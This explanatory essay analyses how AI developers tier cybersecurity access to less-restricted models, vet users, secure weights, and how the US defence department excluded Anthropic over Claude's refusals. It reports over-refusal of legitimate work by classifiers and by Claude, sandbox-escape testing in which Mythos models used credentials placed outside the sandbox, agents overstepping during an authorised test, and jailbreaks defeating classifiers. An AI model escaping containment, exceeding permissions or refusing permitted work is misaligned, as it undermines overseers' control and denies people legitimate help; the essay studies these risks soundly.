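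In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face attack, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, so rules that rely on monitoring a model's conduct can be expensive to follow.

### Selling one skill under different restraints

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, because classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through one of two verification programmes, one for security work and the other for the life sciences.

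The classifiers also block people with good reasons to ask. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, the company says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, and Anthropic could remove them without changing the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training to improve its hacking skills and reduce its refusals. OpenAI offers it through Daybreak, a programme with two access tiers for security workers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the ordinary Sol without the filters that block security work, while Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained models.

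To compare the versions, OpenAI measured how often each responded to advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain administrator rights.

| Version | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards | General | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the security filters | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

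Removing the filters hardly mattered for these requests because Sol still refused nearly all of them. In one example, the user asked for a program that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, which could let a thief into the owner's accounts. Sol refused with or without the filters, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The training had therefore removed a tendency to refuse that made the filters redundant for such requests. OpenAI chose requests where Sol's refusals were a known problem, so the filters may matter more for easier work such as analysing malicious software.

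The change in skill was much smaller and less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into attacks on one benchmark. On a harder one, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when both models had 600. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it meant the extra training to improve both skill and willingness. Still, the share of requests completed rose from 2% to 95% while the change in skill was mixed, which is good evidence that a developer can change this disposition without rebuilding the capability.

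The two approaches require different tests. Anthropic can apply most of what it learns about Mythos's dispositions to Fable because the weights are the same. OpenAI has to test GPT-5.6-Cyber separately because training that removes refusals might also change other habits. It launched the model before publishing a system card (the report of a model's safety tests), which it promised to publish later. OpenAI's *Safety* lists a November 2026 announcement of a successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

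A developer can also vary a model's restraint by account. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Testing Astra through an ordinary account therefore may not show how it treats a higher-risk account.

### What vetting cannot cover

In each of these arrangements, a check on the user replaces some restraint on the model. OpenAI uses identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on permitted use and legal declarations. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security workers to three tiers so that each team could apply for the access that suits its work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

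The check has to be very good to make up for the missing refusals. Suppose 100 criminals each make 100 advanced requests. If they all use Sol with its usual safeguards, it completes 1.5% of the 10,000 requests, or 150. Now suppose they apply for GPT-5.6-Cyber instead, and OpenAI rejects 95 of them. The model completes 95% of the other five's 500 requests, or 475. If OpenAI approved only two, the model would still complete 190, so OpenAI would have to reject at least 99 of the 100 to keep the total below 150.

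Monitoring changes this result. If OpenAI caught each of the five criminals after ten requests and closed their accounts, they would get about 48 requests completed in total. The completion rates are OpenAI's, but the other numbers are invented, and a criminal who knew how to jailbreak Sol would get it to complete more than 1.5% of requests. Still, the example suggests that monitoring approved users may matter as much as choosing them.

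Unapproved people can also get access through someone who has passed the check. An approved employee might sell access, or a thief might steal her password. Some people will go to considerable trouble to get round account rules, such as by creating the networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes in its distillation complaints. From September 2026, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. A key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop a user from running requests for somebody else.

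Fable creates another way around the check, because it is public and runs on the same weights as Mythos. After a jailbreak prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought both models back in July 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". An attacker may still get through by trying many times, so the classifier needs to be paired with a system that detects repeated attempts.

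None of these checks addresses actions the user never asked for. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. In 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5 used passwords or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. An honest customer would have been more likely to encounter this behaviour with the older models, however carefully Anthropic had checked her identity. The Hugging Face attack is a more serious example, since the agents were working for OpenAI itself on an authorised test.

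Vetted security workers may face more of this risk than other customers because they use models with fewer restraints, and their work can bring those models close to important systems. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk of both misuse and misalignment. It advises Daybreak customers to keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, specify what the models may do, and have an automatic reviewer check actions that need extra permissions. But when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it strongly encouraged but did not require customers to use the reviewer in its coding product, so part of the protection depended on their choices.

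### Whether restricting access helps attackers

Anthropic began with a narrow release of Mythos through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that secure the most critical software. OpenAI has argued for wider access, and wants "trusted defenders everywhere" to have advanced models before attackers use similar ones on a large scale. However, it has been more cautious with its strongest model, Astra, which only a small group of testers could initially use for advanced security work.

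The argument against restriction is that it mainly affects people who follow the rules. A criminal can use an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones, get around a closed model's refusals, or share a stolen account. A hospital may forbid its security team to do any of these. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

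During a real attack, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after running into guardrails on American models. To analyse a break-in, a defender has to show the model the attacker's code and ask what it does. An attacker who wanted to improve the code might send the same text. A classifier that reads only the request can't reliably tell the defender from the attacker, but a check on the account holder might. The case therefore supports giving known defenders better access before an attack, since a company can't wait for an application to be approved while someone is inside its network. It is weaker evidence for giving everyone the unrestricted model.

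Supporters of a narrow release can cite the first users' results. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme confirmed at least 129,000 software flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says used to take a larger team several months. If attackers had received the model at the same time, they could have looked for the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

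But the organisations reported these flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many have been fixed. Anthropic expects checking and repair to become the bottleneck. If a company finds 1,000 flaws a week and can fix 600, a better model only makes the list of unrepaired flaws grow faster. A head start then helps less than one would expect from the number of flaws found, unless the company also hires people to fix them.

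The length of the head start also matters. Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October, about six months after the pilot began. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so some attackers may soon have had comparable skill. Mythos could, however, have been further ahead than the models used for that estimate. Defenders outside the pilot may therefore have had little time with the best model before attackers caught up. A developer could test whether this matters by giving organisations access in stages and comparing how quickly they repair serious flaws.

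Anthropic also offers a compromise that restricts what the model can be used for instead of who can use it. Business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. They get much of the benefit of Mythos's skill without access to a general-purpose model that will discuss any attack. Claude Security would help a company check its own software, but it might not help one that needs to understand an attack in progress, as Hugging Face did.

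### Protecting or publishing the weights

All these access tiers depend on the developer controlling the weights. Someone who steals the weights avoids the safeguards and can retrain the model, so selling a restrained version does not reduce the need to secure its weights.

Under the EU code, developers should protect a model against theft and unauthorised release until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The code exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, since theft adds little danger when a better model is freely available. But capabilities don't all rise together, as GLM-5.2's results showed, so a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at a dangerous skill. To justify an exemption, a developer should compare the models on each dangerous skill separately.

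A developer can't recall published weights or stop people from retraining them. Before an open release, the developer therefore needs to test what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and given it good tools, not just whether it refuses.

A developer could still publish a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge. The filtering experiments suggest that this works better for specialised biology than for hacking, so a single rule for all open-weight models would either allow too much in one area or forbid too much in another. A better rule would depend on how hard it is to restore each dangerous skill, and the developer would have to say which attackers it was trying to stop.

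The decision should also account for the benefits of openness. When Hugging Face was under attack, it could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone's permission. Closed developers could provide part of that benefit by approving likely victims in advance, but they would still decide who qualifies and could withdraw access later. The defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows why a customer might object to that.

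### The defence department and Anthropic

The US defence department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the company said that, as far as it knew, these exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. It also said that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards.

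The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news report. Those uses are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic names.

In March 2026, after negotiations failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on one of them. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting the government's actions "slim". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*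 (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found that designation invalid and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It interpreted the second law as covering a supplier that creates a risk without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malicious intent.

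Anthropic could change its terms in a new contract and switch off any filter it ran, but a trained refusal would remain even if the department ran Claude on its own computers, beyond Anthropic's reach. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even then. A customer who wants the capability without the developer's restrictions may therefore need a differently trained model as well as a different contract.

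The department's concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether a tool will work before relying on it. But Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency are poor evidence of how often it would refuse in a military operation, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved those refusals. The department could have tested Claude on realistic orders, varied the evidence that each order was lawful, and measured how often it refused. This test would show how much of the problem came from Claude's dispositions and how much from the contract, though it would not settle whether Anthropic should be allowed to set limits.

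The ruling could also affect other developers, since most assistant models refuse some requests. In October, 17 former national security officials argued that companies can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The majority based its decision on one law and gave the government considerable latitude on national security, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to an ordinary customer. Fear of losing government contracts could still influence how developers train their models.

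On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

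Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and had begun to use advanced models tuned for military work. This resembles MacAskill and Davidson's imagined case in which an army replaces a principled model with a more obedient one, although Claude had not sabotaged anything.

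Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's models. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal agencies were asking for both the model and the guidance in June. By December, approved security teams across the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service. Vetting works for these teams because they and Anthropic agree that finding and repairing software flaws is a proper use of the model. Vetting could not have resolved the dispute with the defence department, because Anthropic never doubted the department's identity.
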